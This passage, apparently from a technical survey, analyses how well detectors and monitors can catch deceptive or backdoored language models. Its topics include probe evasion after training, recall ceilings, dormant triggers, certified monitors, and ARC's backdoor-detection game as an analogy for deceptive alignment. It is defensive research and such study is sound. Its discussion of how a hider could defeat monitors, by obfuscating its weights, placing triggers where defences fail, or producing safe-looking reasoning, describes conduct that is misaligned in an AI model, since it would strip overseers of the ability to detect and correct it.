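|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.050 |

In the first row the errors are independent, and training against the first detector was clearly worthwhile. In the second row the result is about the same as the 0.024 the auditor would have reached by auditing the untrained model with a single detector. In the last two rows she is worse off, even though the held-out detector's overall recall is 90% in every row.

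She can estimate which row applies by collecting lies that the training detector misses and running the held-out detector only on those. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the lies that remain after training aren't a random sample of the missed ones, and training may produce new kinds of lies.

Two linear probes trained on the same labelled examples are likely to share many errors. Using different kinds of tools should help, but McGrath concedes that the most successful interpretability tools so far all make the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If a model's representation of deception violates that assumption, all of these tools may miss it. He is more hopeful about tools that can express a wider range of patterns, such as language models trained to interpret another model's activations.

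Training can also create a correlation that wasn't there before, as with the evasion in section 4 that carried over to unseen monitors. Something similar happens with a model's written reasoning. Some researchers had proposed training only against monitors that see the model's final output, so that its reasoning would remain an independent check. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this training can still make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, and training reinforces that reasoning because it makes safe-looking outputs more likely. The paper introduces two countermeasures that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

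A held-out detector also becomes less informative if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Suppose a training method produces a deceptive model 95% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of those with no false alarms. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, it takes about seven attempts on average to get a pass, and the first model to pass has about a 66% chance of being deceptive. An auditor who hears only about the final test, and still starts from a 20% probability of deception, would estimate that chance at 2.4%, so she needs to know how many earlier models failed.

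## What any detector can guarantee

Probability theory sets some limits that apply to every detector reading the same data. Testing existing detectors can't show how far they could improve, because when one probe fails, someone may still build a better one.

### A ceiling on recall

Suppose ten companies, including Bird Labs, sell cloud storage. When asked to recommend one, a harmless model names each with probability 0.1, while a model with a hidden goal always names Bird Labs. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Here that event is "the model names Bird Labs", which has probability 0.1 for the harmless model and 1 for the model with the hidden goal, so the distance is 0.9. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

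An alarm is also an event. Its probability is the recall when the case is harmful and the false positive rate when the case is harmless. The difference between the two therefore can't be larger than the largest difference for any event:

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.05 and the auditor allows 1% false positives, recall is at most 6%. At that recall, if she initially gives the model a 0.2 probability of having a hidden goal, her estimate would fall only to about 0.19 if there were no alarm and rise only to 0.6 if there were one. A larger probe or more training data can't raise the limit on recall if the detector reads the same input. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) discusses the same limit for detectors of AI-written text, which must all get worse as AI writing comes to resemble human writing.

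One detector that reaches the limit raises an alarm whenever what it reads is more probable in a harmful case than in a harmless one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as stated in *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), the best test's miss rate and false positive rate add up to exactly 1 minus the distance.

However, a gap of 0.9 does not guarantee 90% recall at a low false positive rate. At a distance of 0.9, the best detector with 1% false positives has a recall of anywhere from 10% to 91%, depending on the two distributions. The cloud example is the worst case. Its best detector flags every mention of Bird Labs, which catches every biased recommendation but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. If the auditor tolerates only 1% false positives, she has to ignore nine out of ten mentions at random, and her recall drops to 10%.

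Collecting more responses from the same model increases the distance. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that if single observations have distance τ, m independent ones have distance at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m. With τ = 0.05, reaching a distance of 0.9 takes at least 45 responses. That many is enough if the harmful model does something in 5% of its responses that a harmless model never does. If the harmful model instead does something ordinary 55% of the time rather than 50%, the auditor needs about 1,100 responses. In such cases, the required number grows with 1/τ².

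### From outputs to activations

A second result favours the searcher. A language model computes its output from its activations, apart from the random draws that select each token. Suppose the auditor has the full record, meaning every activation for every token together with those draws. She can then run any output detector on the record by working out the output first. Every event about outputs is therefore also an event about records, with the same probability, and so

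distance between records ≥ distance between outputs.

If harmful and harmless outputs differ by 0.9, some detector that uses the full record has a recall at least 0.9 higher than its false positive rate. This holds no matter how training or an attacker has changed the activations. A hider can reduce the difference between the records below 0.9 only by making the harmful outputs more like harmless ones, which may make them less harmful.

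Activation monitors can still fail, as they did in section 4, because a probe reduces the record to a single score. Two sets of records can be 0.9 apart and still produce identical distributions of scores. The theorem covers only the record as a whole, so it does not rule out an obfuscated representation that hides the property from one way of reading the record.

The detector in the proof may also ignore the activations and read only the output, so the full record is at least as informative as the text, but not necessarily more so. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) notes that recent studies found no consistent improvement over text-only baselines from using activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 activation readers on 15 models with the models' own behaviour at a matched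 false alarm rate, and found that faithful monitors worked no better.

### Finding the detector

The theorem guarantees a detector for each harmful model, but the detector may differ from model to model. An auditor has to choose a detector before she knows which harmful model she is facing, so she needs one that works for all of them, and such a detector may not exist.

Suppose a model may be promoting any one of the ten cloud companies, and the auditor sees a single recommendation. For each company, a detector that flags its name has a gap of 0.9, but the auditor has to choose one detector for all ten. A harmless model names each company equally often, so her false positive rate is the average of the detector's alarm probabilities over the ten names. The hider promotes the company with the lowest alarm probability, which can't be above the average. So she can't guarantee a recall higher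 than her false positive rate.

She can solve the problem here by asking the same model for more recommendations. If she asks three times and raises an alarm when all three names match, she catches every promoter and flags only 1% of harmless models. She can do this because she knows what kind of goal to look for.

In general, building the best detector requires knowing how records are distributed in both harmful and harmless cases, but most of an auditor's harmful examples come from models in which researchers planted the goals. The best detector may also be impractical to compute. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) recounts a proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can recognise certain altered models even from their complete description.

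When nothing is hiding, a better detector can be easy to find. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), AI agents wrote programs along with checks meant to detect when the programs stopped working. After the environment changed, the checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five domains. The programs' own records contained evidence of the failures, and adding checks on 32 randomly chosen relations in those records caught most of the ones that had been missed. Randomly chosen checks would be less likely to work this well against a hider who adapts to them.

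### Dormant goals and identical outputs

Srivastava shows that if at most a share ε of test inputs trigger a hidden goal, and the model otherwise responds like a safe one, the output distance for one random test input is at most ε. With ε = 0.001 and 1% false positives, recall on one input is at most 1.1%. An auditor needs about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance that at least one triggers the goal. If the triggers are scattered at random, choosing each input based on earlier responses doesn't help, because the chance that m inputs include a trigger is still at most mε.

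The triggers may be far more common in use than in testing, and a test set that contains none gives the same results whether the additional risk they cause is large or zero. Srivastava proves that if the expected number of triggers in the test set is at most 1/6, then in the worst case any estimate of the risk in use has an average error of at least 5/24 of that additional risk.

The activations might differ even while the goal is dormant, and a probe could then find the goal. But when the outputs are the same, the inequality guarantees only that the distance between records is at least zero. The same problem arises with two models that both behave well in a test, one because it is honest and the other because it expects to be tested.

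*SIFT* (2026) proves that a detector that sees only responses must give the same score to two mechanisms that respond identically to every available test. A more powerful detector or more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that hide an ability. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can act as though it drew no others. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour can't detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

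Mahran's argument also covers probes. If a probe gives the same clean reading for several internal states, that reading can't rule out any of them. Another monitor helps only if it distinguishes two cases that get the same reading from every existing monitor.

### How far an activation has to move

An auditor can get a stronger guarantee if she can limit how far the hider moves the activations. Let x be the list of activations that a linear probe reads and w its list of weights, with length ‖w‖. Suppose the score lies m above the alarm threshold. If the activations change by δ, the score changes by w·δ, which is never larger in size than ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. To escape the alarm, the activations therefore have to move at least

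m / ‖w‖.

If a linear probe's score is above the threshold by a margin of 3 and its weight vector has length 0.5, the activations must move a distance of at least 6 to bring the score down to the threshold. A move of exactly 6 is enough if it goes directly against the weight vector. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the same proof for a linear classifier. Rescaling the probe doesn't increase this distance, because doubling all the weights also doubles the margin.

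A limit on how far a hider can move activations can give a detection floor. If 80% of the harmful activations in a test set are more than 2 past the probe's threshold, a hider who can move each of them by at most 2 can't reduce the probe's recall on that set below 0.8. Whether 2 is a large allowance depends on how much activations in that layer normally vary.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin et al., 2026) extends the calculation to a detector that raises an alarm when enough layers vote for it. The paper's version measures how far a harmless input's activations must move to cause a false alarm, but the same reasoning applies to a hider trying to avoid an alarm. Suppose an alarm needs five votes and ten layers are voting for it. The hider has to change six votes, so if he adds the same change to every layer, it must be at least as long as the sixth-smallest of the ten distances needed to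 change each layer's vote. In general, the paper's corresponding figure is only a lower limit, not exact as Chen and colleagues say, because a single change usually can't take the shortest route in several layers at once.

The distance is hard to limit because an attacker usually changes the prompt rather than the activations, and a small change to the text can grow as it passes through the layers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) bounds a network's sensitivity by multiplying the sensitivities of its layers. If each of 30 layers can at most double a change, the bound is a factor of about a billion. The actual growth may be far smaller, but the guarantee has to cover any growth up to the bound. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines ordinary typing errors, which can shift activations and make probes less accurate even when the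 model still understands the request the same way.

The effect of a weight change on the activations is even harder to bound. The change alters the activations for every input, and training can make thousands of such changes. Limiting how much the outputs change doesn't limit how far the activations move, because two models can produce the same text from very different activations.

### Certified monitors in 2025 and 2026

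Several recent projects try to prove that a monitor works for a whole region of inputs or activations. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) checked three classifiers that flag toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded each classifier's last layer of activations for 10,000 toxic examples and drew boxes around the resulting points. For a linear score, the lowest-scoring point in a box can be found by taking the lower-scoring end of the box in each direction. In every configuration they tried, this point scored below the alarm threshold, so none of the classifiers passed.

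A failure of this kind doesn't show that an attack exists. The worst corner combines extreme values in every direction, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn it back into text to see whether any prompt would reach it. Passing would also have shown little, because in an earlier check, a single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. Coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced recall against false positives. These figures assume that harmful activations are drawn at random from the fitted distribution, so a hider who can choose his activations could place them in the part below the threshold.

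*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a detector's verdict on a prompt if the verdict stays the same whenever the numbers representing the prompt's tokens change by no more than a fixed amount. Replacing even one word may change them by more than that, so the certificate isn't guaranteed to cover any rewording.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that makes a million randomly altered copies of a harmful prompt's text and counts how many the detector flags. If an attacker changes only a few tokens, the altered copies of the edited prompt have nearly the same distribution as those of the original. The share of flagged copies can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions. This guarantees robustness to small edits with 99% confidence for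 each prompt, but certifying 50 prompts in each configuration took about two weeks on eight high-end processors.

All of these certificates assume a fixed classifier, so none covers a model that further training has changed, which is the case that matters most when training causes the hiding.

### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

Image researchers have spent longer on a similar problem, in which a tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, first released in 2021, that detecting such changes is closely linked to classifying the altered pictures correctly. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier.

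His detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust at distance e for a picture if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance e. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance e/2. If the detector labels a picture, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within e/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that one's label.

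To prove this, suppose an attacker has moved the original picture by at most e/2. The search must find a picture, because the original is within e/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is also within e/2 of the altered one, so it is within e of the original. The detector is robust at that distance and has not rejected the picture, so its label is correct.

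The search makes the classifier very slow, since the detector is usually a neural network and there is no efficient way to search all the pictures around a given one. But the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be, so a claim that implies a far more robust classifier deserves suspicion even if that classifier is slow. He also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at e/2 yields a slow detector robust at e.

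Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known ones. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% against changes of size 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. This would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, when the best known classifier managed 30%. Another detector was reported to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often turn one digit into another, and no detector could catch the change.

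Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to them. The theorem can't show that a claim is false, since the detector might be an unnoticed breakthrough, but stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Results for two methods with proven robustness fit the theorem well. A certified classifier had 39% accuracy at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

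Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too computationally demanding to use and look for a faster way to turn a classifier into a detector. Their method measures how far the top label's score is ahead of the runner-up's. An attacker who wants a picture of a cat classified as a dog has to erase the cat's lead before the dog can gain one. If there is a limit on how fast the network's scores change as the picture changes, a small change can't give the dog a large lead. A detector that flags every picture with a small enough lead therefore catches every successful attack within the chosen distance.

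Ordinary networks have no useful known limit on how fast their scores change, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a limit near each picture. On one such network, their detectors rejected every attack tested within a chosen distance of the original picture, and the proof covered 62–82% of those attacks. Checking whether the proof covers a given attack requires the original picture, which a defender doesn't have when the attack arrives. At one distance, a detector also flagged 93.6% of harmless pictures, though this fell to 32.2% after the classifier had been trained to be more robust. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attacks beyond the chosen distance.

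Tramèr's theorem can apply to language models, with distance measured by the number of changed words. It applies to a monitor that can answer "harmful" or "harmless" or pass the case to a human reviewer. A probe that can only give the two answers is already a classifier, so the theorem adds nothing. A claim that a monitor with a reviewer withstands any ten changed words implies that there is a slow classifier that withstands any five without the reviewer. To judge whether the claim is plausible, an auditor would need reliable figures for how many changed words the best text classifiers can withstand. She would also have to check that ten changed words can't turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

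## A game of planting and detecting backdoors

The certificates in section 6 apply to a classifier that stays fixed while somebody changes its input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) let an attacker change the classifier itself, and work out how well the best possible defender can do. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that they study this because current training methods make a model behave well on average but give no good guarantee about its worst behaviour.

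The defender in this game receives one input and has to say whether it is a trigger for the model in front of her, so she doesn't have to find the trigger herself. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all, without any particular input to check, is harder. As mentioned in section 6, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can be impossible for any efficient test under standard cryptographic assumptions. Checking inputs as they arrive is still useful, because a monitor that recognises a trigger can stop the model before it acts.

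### The order of moves

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1, like a model that only answers yes or no. Both players know the class of functions that the attacker may use, such as all networks of a certain size. The defender fixes her detection strategy first, and the attacker knows it. Then the game goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
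2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, and the inputs on which the two differ may have a total probability of at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. She has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function she receives and can run it on as many random inputs as she likes, but she never sees the other function. She can win half the time by guessing. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. This is the kind of guarantee required in section 1, since the attacker knows the detection strategy before moving.

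### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could find two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. He could call either function the original, so the defender could not tell from the functions alone which one has the backdoor. Drawing the trigger at random, after the attacker has committed to f, removes this symmetry.

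The timing matters as much as the randomness, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose the class consists of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and that n = 20, so there are about a million inputs, all equally likely. If the attacker sees the random trigger before choosing f, he can choose the f that outputs 1 at the trigger. For f* he can then choose a function that outputs 1 at some other random input, so that f and f* differ on only two of the million or so inputs.

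The attacker has removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one. The defender now receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. In both cases, she sees a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with another, unrelated random input. Once the attacker makes a small correction for coincidences, the two cases look exactly alike, so she can only guess.

The rules require him to choose f before the draw. The trigger will almost certainly be an input on which f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input she receives, and she will be wrong about one time in a million.

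### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, the class of rules that flag every payment above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters any single payment, because some cut-offs flag it and others don't. It can't shatter a set of two, because any cut-off that flags a $10 payment also flags a $20 one. Rules that flag every payment between two limits have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four labellings of two payments, but with three payments they can't flag the smallest and the largest without also flagging the one in between.

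The functions that output 1 on only one input also have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. An attacker who sees the trigger too early can therefore prevent the defender from doing better than guessing, even in one of the simplest classes of functions.

### How well the best defender can do

Write d for the VC dimension. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest confidence she can guarantee is

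the larger of 1/2 and 1 − c × d × ε,

where c stays between fixed limits. The full proof shows that the attacker can make her fail with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2, as long as this is below 1/2, and that she can keep the probability of failure below 15dε. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best possible defender fails with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.015. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), the attacker can hold her to guessing.

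A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against in this game. The defender already has the suspicious input, so a small ε only restricts what the attacker can do to the function. Rarer backdoors are harder to find for an auditor who tests random inputs, as in section 6, because triggers that are a thousand times rarer take about a thousand times as many tests to find.

In the attacker's half of the proof, the attacker picks d inputs that the class shatters. He makes one of them very common and gives each of the other d − 1 a probability of ε. He then tosses a coin for each rare input to decide what f outputs there. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, he flips the output at that input and leaves the rest alone. He can always do this because the class contains a function for every pattern of outputs on these d inputs, and the change affects only one input, which has probability ε.

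A row of fair coin tosses with one coin turned over looks like any other row, so the defender can't tell whether the attacker has flipped anything. She receives a rare input with probability (d − 1)ε, and is then wrong half the time. In the numerical example, the 999 rare inputs have a total probability of 0.000999, so she fails with a probability of about 0.0005.

The defender predicts what f would output on the input she has received, and raises an alarm if the function she was given outputs something else. She makes this prediction with a 1994 method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Given m − 1 random inputs with their correct labels, the method predicts the label of one more random input with an error rate of at most d/m. With d = 1,000 and 200,000 labelled inputs, this bound is about 0.5%.

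But she has to get the labels from the function she is given, which may be f*. A label is wrong when she samples an input on which f and f* differ, and the chance of this is up to ε for each sample. More samples improve the prediction but also raise the chance that at least one label is wrong. She sets m to about 1/(5ε), or 200,000 in the example, so that the chance of any wrong label in a batch is at most 20%. She then repeats the prediction many times with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

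If she has received f, all the labels are right, and on average at most a fraction d/m of the votes are wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least half the votes are, so this happens with probability at most 2d/m, or 1%.

If she has received f* with the trigger, the vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the batches contain a wrong label, or if at least a quarter of the votes would have been wrong even with the right labels. The batches are independent and on average at most 20% contain a wrong label, so the chance that 25% or more do is at most e^(−r/200) for r votes, or less than one in 20,000 for 2,000 votes. The second kind of failure has a probability of at most 4d/m, or 2%. Averaging over the coin toss gives an upper limit of 3d/m = 15dε, or about 1.5%.

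Voting can make the contaminated batches harmless, but it can't remove the last 2%, because all the votes are about the same input, and an input that is hard to predict from one batch may be hard to predict from nearly all of them. This part of the proof also depends on the trigger being random. The error rate of d/m is an average over random inputs, and it applies to the trigger only because the trigger is drawn at random from the same distribution.

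Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from a 2022 proof by Hanneke and others about poisoned training data. They describe the idea as regularisation, meaning a preference for more ordinary functions. When ε is small compared with 1/d, a backdoored function has to be an unusual member of its class, and new functions learned from its outputs will usually be more ordinary.

Another defence doesn't learn from samples. The defender draws a function at random from the class, with much higher probability for functions that agree closely with the one she was given, and checks whether the two functions give the same output on the suspicious input. With a suitable starting distribution over the class, this strategy fails with probability of order dε log(1/dε), which is only slightly worse than the defence that learns from samples.

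The voting defence's 1.5% failure rate overstates how useful it would be as a running monitor. In the game, a coin flip makes half of all inputs triggers. If only one input in a million were a trigger, the 1% false-alarm limit would still allow up to 10,000 false alarms for each trigger, so the monitor would need a way to handle flagged inputs with little effort.

### Defenders with limited time

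The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so it soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning that a defender can handle them in polynomial time. This is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ. The attacker's ε must again be small, this time below the inverse of some polynomial.

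Efficiently learnable classes are also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can take labelled random inputs and, in polynomial time, very probably find a function with as low an error rate as the user asked for. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method and otherwise follows the same plan. For a failure probability of δ, she needs just over 200 × ln(1/δ) votes, or 922 when δ is 1%.

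Defence can also be possible where learning isn't. One example is a class of 2^n functions whose outputs all come from coin tosses recorded in an enormous table. Any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that differs only rarely from f, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. But no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. The proof gives every program instant access to the table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that defence without efficient learning is also possible for functions a computer can actually evaluate.

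That example is artificial because the attacker has no legal move. This can be fixed by letting each function's description include one exception, an input at which the function gives some other output. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether her input is the exception.

### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most s leaves. The defender runs the tree once, counts the bits it reads, and raises an alarm if there are too many.

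This works because few inputs reach deep leaves. If a path checks k different bits, a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs follows it. She raises an alarm when this fraction is at most δ/s. There are at most s such leaves, so a random input reaches one of them with probability at most δ.

Suppose the trigger's path has k questions in the original tree and k* in the backdoored one. Any input with the same answers to all those questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. At least a share 2^(−k−k*) of inputs have these answers, and the rules let the trees disagree on at most a share ε. If ε is small enough, at least one of the two paths must be long. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger's path in that tree is probably short, which means the long path is in the backdoored tree.

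With 1,000 leaves and a permitted failure probability of 1%, the defender raises an alarm if the input passes through 17 or more questions before reaching a leaf. The proof then covers every backdoor with ε below one in ten billion. She needs no random samples, while any learning algorithm would need many.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it uses how a function computes its output on the given input. They would like such defences for richer classes of functions, but an example by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. He found a formula built from "and" and "or" that differs from a simple original on exactly one input, the trigger. Checking each gate (a single "and" or "or" step) for an unusual combination of values would not catch the trigger, because every gate receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. An equivalent formula does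 contain a part that almost never switches on except at the trigger. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it, and a monitor that checks a neural network's activations one at a time could face the same problem.

### When no efficient defence exists

Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that the attacker wins for general Boolean circuits of polynomial size, meaning that this class is not efficiently defendable. Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates, and those of polynomial size are about as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

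The proof uses an original function whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. The attacker changes the output only at the trigger, and scrambling the circuit hides the change. The defender can't predict the right output or find the change by reading the circuit, so no polynomial-time strategy lets her beat guessing by more than a negligible amount.

The only obstacle here is computing time. The VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n, while the attacker changes the output on one input in 2^n, so for large n a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. A defender with the secret key would also find the trigger easily.

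| Class of functions | Efficient learning | Efficient defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random tables that programs can consult | No | Yes |
| Small decision trees, uniform inputs | Not known from random examples alone | Yes, in one evaluation |
| Shallow circuits | No, under a cryptographic assumption | Open question |
| General polynomial-size circuits | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

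Christiano and colleagues most want somebody to settle the case of shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. They still have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### Can training produce such a backdoor?

The circuit attacker writes his function directly. Most published attacks on language models instead add examples with a harmful response to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can affect training only through the labels of examples can't achieve the same kind of secrecy.

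If an attacker can put a trigger rule into a model by training it on labelled examples, then that training is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain the rule too. The defender can't learn a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, but the attacker can't train such a rule into a model either.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in a list of numbers. The attacked models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. When the rule instead combined all the positions using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, which is chance, although the models had memorised most of their training labels. That rule was too small to be cryptographically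 secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training failed on it.

The defender needs representative inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to a model's weights doesn't provide them. In another experiment, an existing search tool proposed likely triggers for rules that required several strings to appear together. The labels were good enough for rules with up to eight strings, though the defender usually needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody planted would start with no labelled triggers. The proof also assumes that the training inputs resemble those on which the backdoor later has to work, but a model's hidden goal may appear only in situations that training never included.

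### How well a deceptive model fits the game

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when its input contains signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. The original function represents a cooperative model, the backdoored function represents a deceptive one, and the trigger represents an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

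ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives a reason to expect a small ε. If the two models disagreed on a fraction of inputs much larger than 1/d, the training data would include some of those inputs, and ordinary training would remove the deceptive behaviour. This assumes that developers increase the amount of training data in line with the number of parameters, which for a neural network is similar to the VC dimension. If ε is this small, a defender with unlimited time could detect the trigger.

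However, the proven limit is very strict for a large model. A failure probability of 15dε is better than guessing only if ε is below 1/(30d). If d is 100 billion, the disagreement must be on fewer than one input in three trillion. ARC notes that such theoretical bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and that a defence based on learning would benefit if learning works better in practice than in theory.

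The theorem also covers only goals that almost never show in the model's behavior. The model in section 1 promoted Bird Labs when serving enterprise customers. If those customers send 30% of the requests, ε could be as high as 0.3, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than chance for any class with a VC dimension of 5 or more. Ordinary testing with enterprise requests would work better in that case.

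A more serious problem is that a deceptive model's triggers aren't random. The model stops cooperating when it concludes that this is safe. In the numerical example, the proof allows the defender's vote to be wrong on up to 1% of inputs, which is 10,000 times the probability that a backdoor needs when ε is one in a million. A random trigger will rarely fall among the inputs where the vote is wrong, but a hider who could choose would put all his triggers there, and the vote would miss every one. Section 2 distinguished average recall from a detection floor, and the defender in this game can rely on the average because the trigger is chosen at random.

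ARC accepts that its learning defence seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's outputs and expects them to behave like the original. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training again on similar data may produce another. The new models would then agree with the suspect one at the trigger, so the vote would raise no alarm. ARC worries that many other ways of favouring ordinary functions would also favour deception, for instance because goal-directed reasoning is a more general strategy than the alternatives.

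A trained model may also have no clean original. In the game, f is the original because the attacker committed to it first, and the defender must work out what it would have output. A developer who trains one model and gets a deceptive one never had a cooperative version. She could imagine many cooperative models that match hers on nearly all inputs, but they might disagree with one another on the input in question, and the game provides no rule for choosing among them. Christiano and colleagues have some hope that the defence that draws a similar function at random could help here, because it might detect strange behaviour in f itself.

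They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better than learning does. If a deceptive model has an internal process for determining whether it is in training, a defender might notice that process behaving differently on a trigger. However, the same process might run on every input and give a different result on only a few. The defender would then have to recognise the result as well as the process.

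Obfuscation could defeat a mechanistic defence, although ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the circuit in the proof. Looser obfuscation is more plausible, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks. A developer has an advantage over the defender in the game because she can watch the whole training process, which ARC compares to having the attacker's secret key.

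ARC suggests changing the game to make it more like deceptive alignment. The attacker could have less computing time, or the defender could see a record of the attacker's computation, as a developer can see the training run. Another version would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it passes some test that takes a lot of computation to run.

### ARC's later work

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 toward the more specific problem of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. ARC wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often the model does things too rare for random tests to find.

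*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that analysing a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody could obfuscate its weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training, record each new structure as it forms in the weights, and use those records to improve its estimates. The account describes this monitoring as necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't do it.

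So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. The average is over random settings of the weights, so the result gives little information about trained weights. For the step of finding and using structure, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, according to the account.

In this programme, mechanistic anomaly detection is the approach most similar to the backdoor game. It involves understanding why a model does well in training, then raising an alarm when the model produces a good-looking result for a different reason. A deceptive model might still pass, because it could cooperate in training and defect later for the same reason, that each served its goal at the time. According to the account, nobody has managed to state the approach as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly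 set it aside while studying why models do well in training.

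## Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

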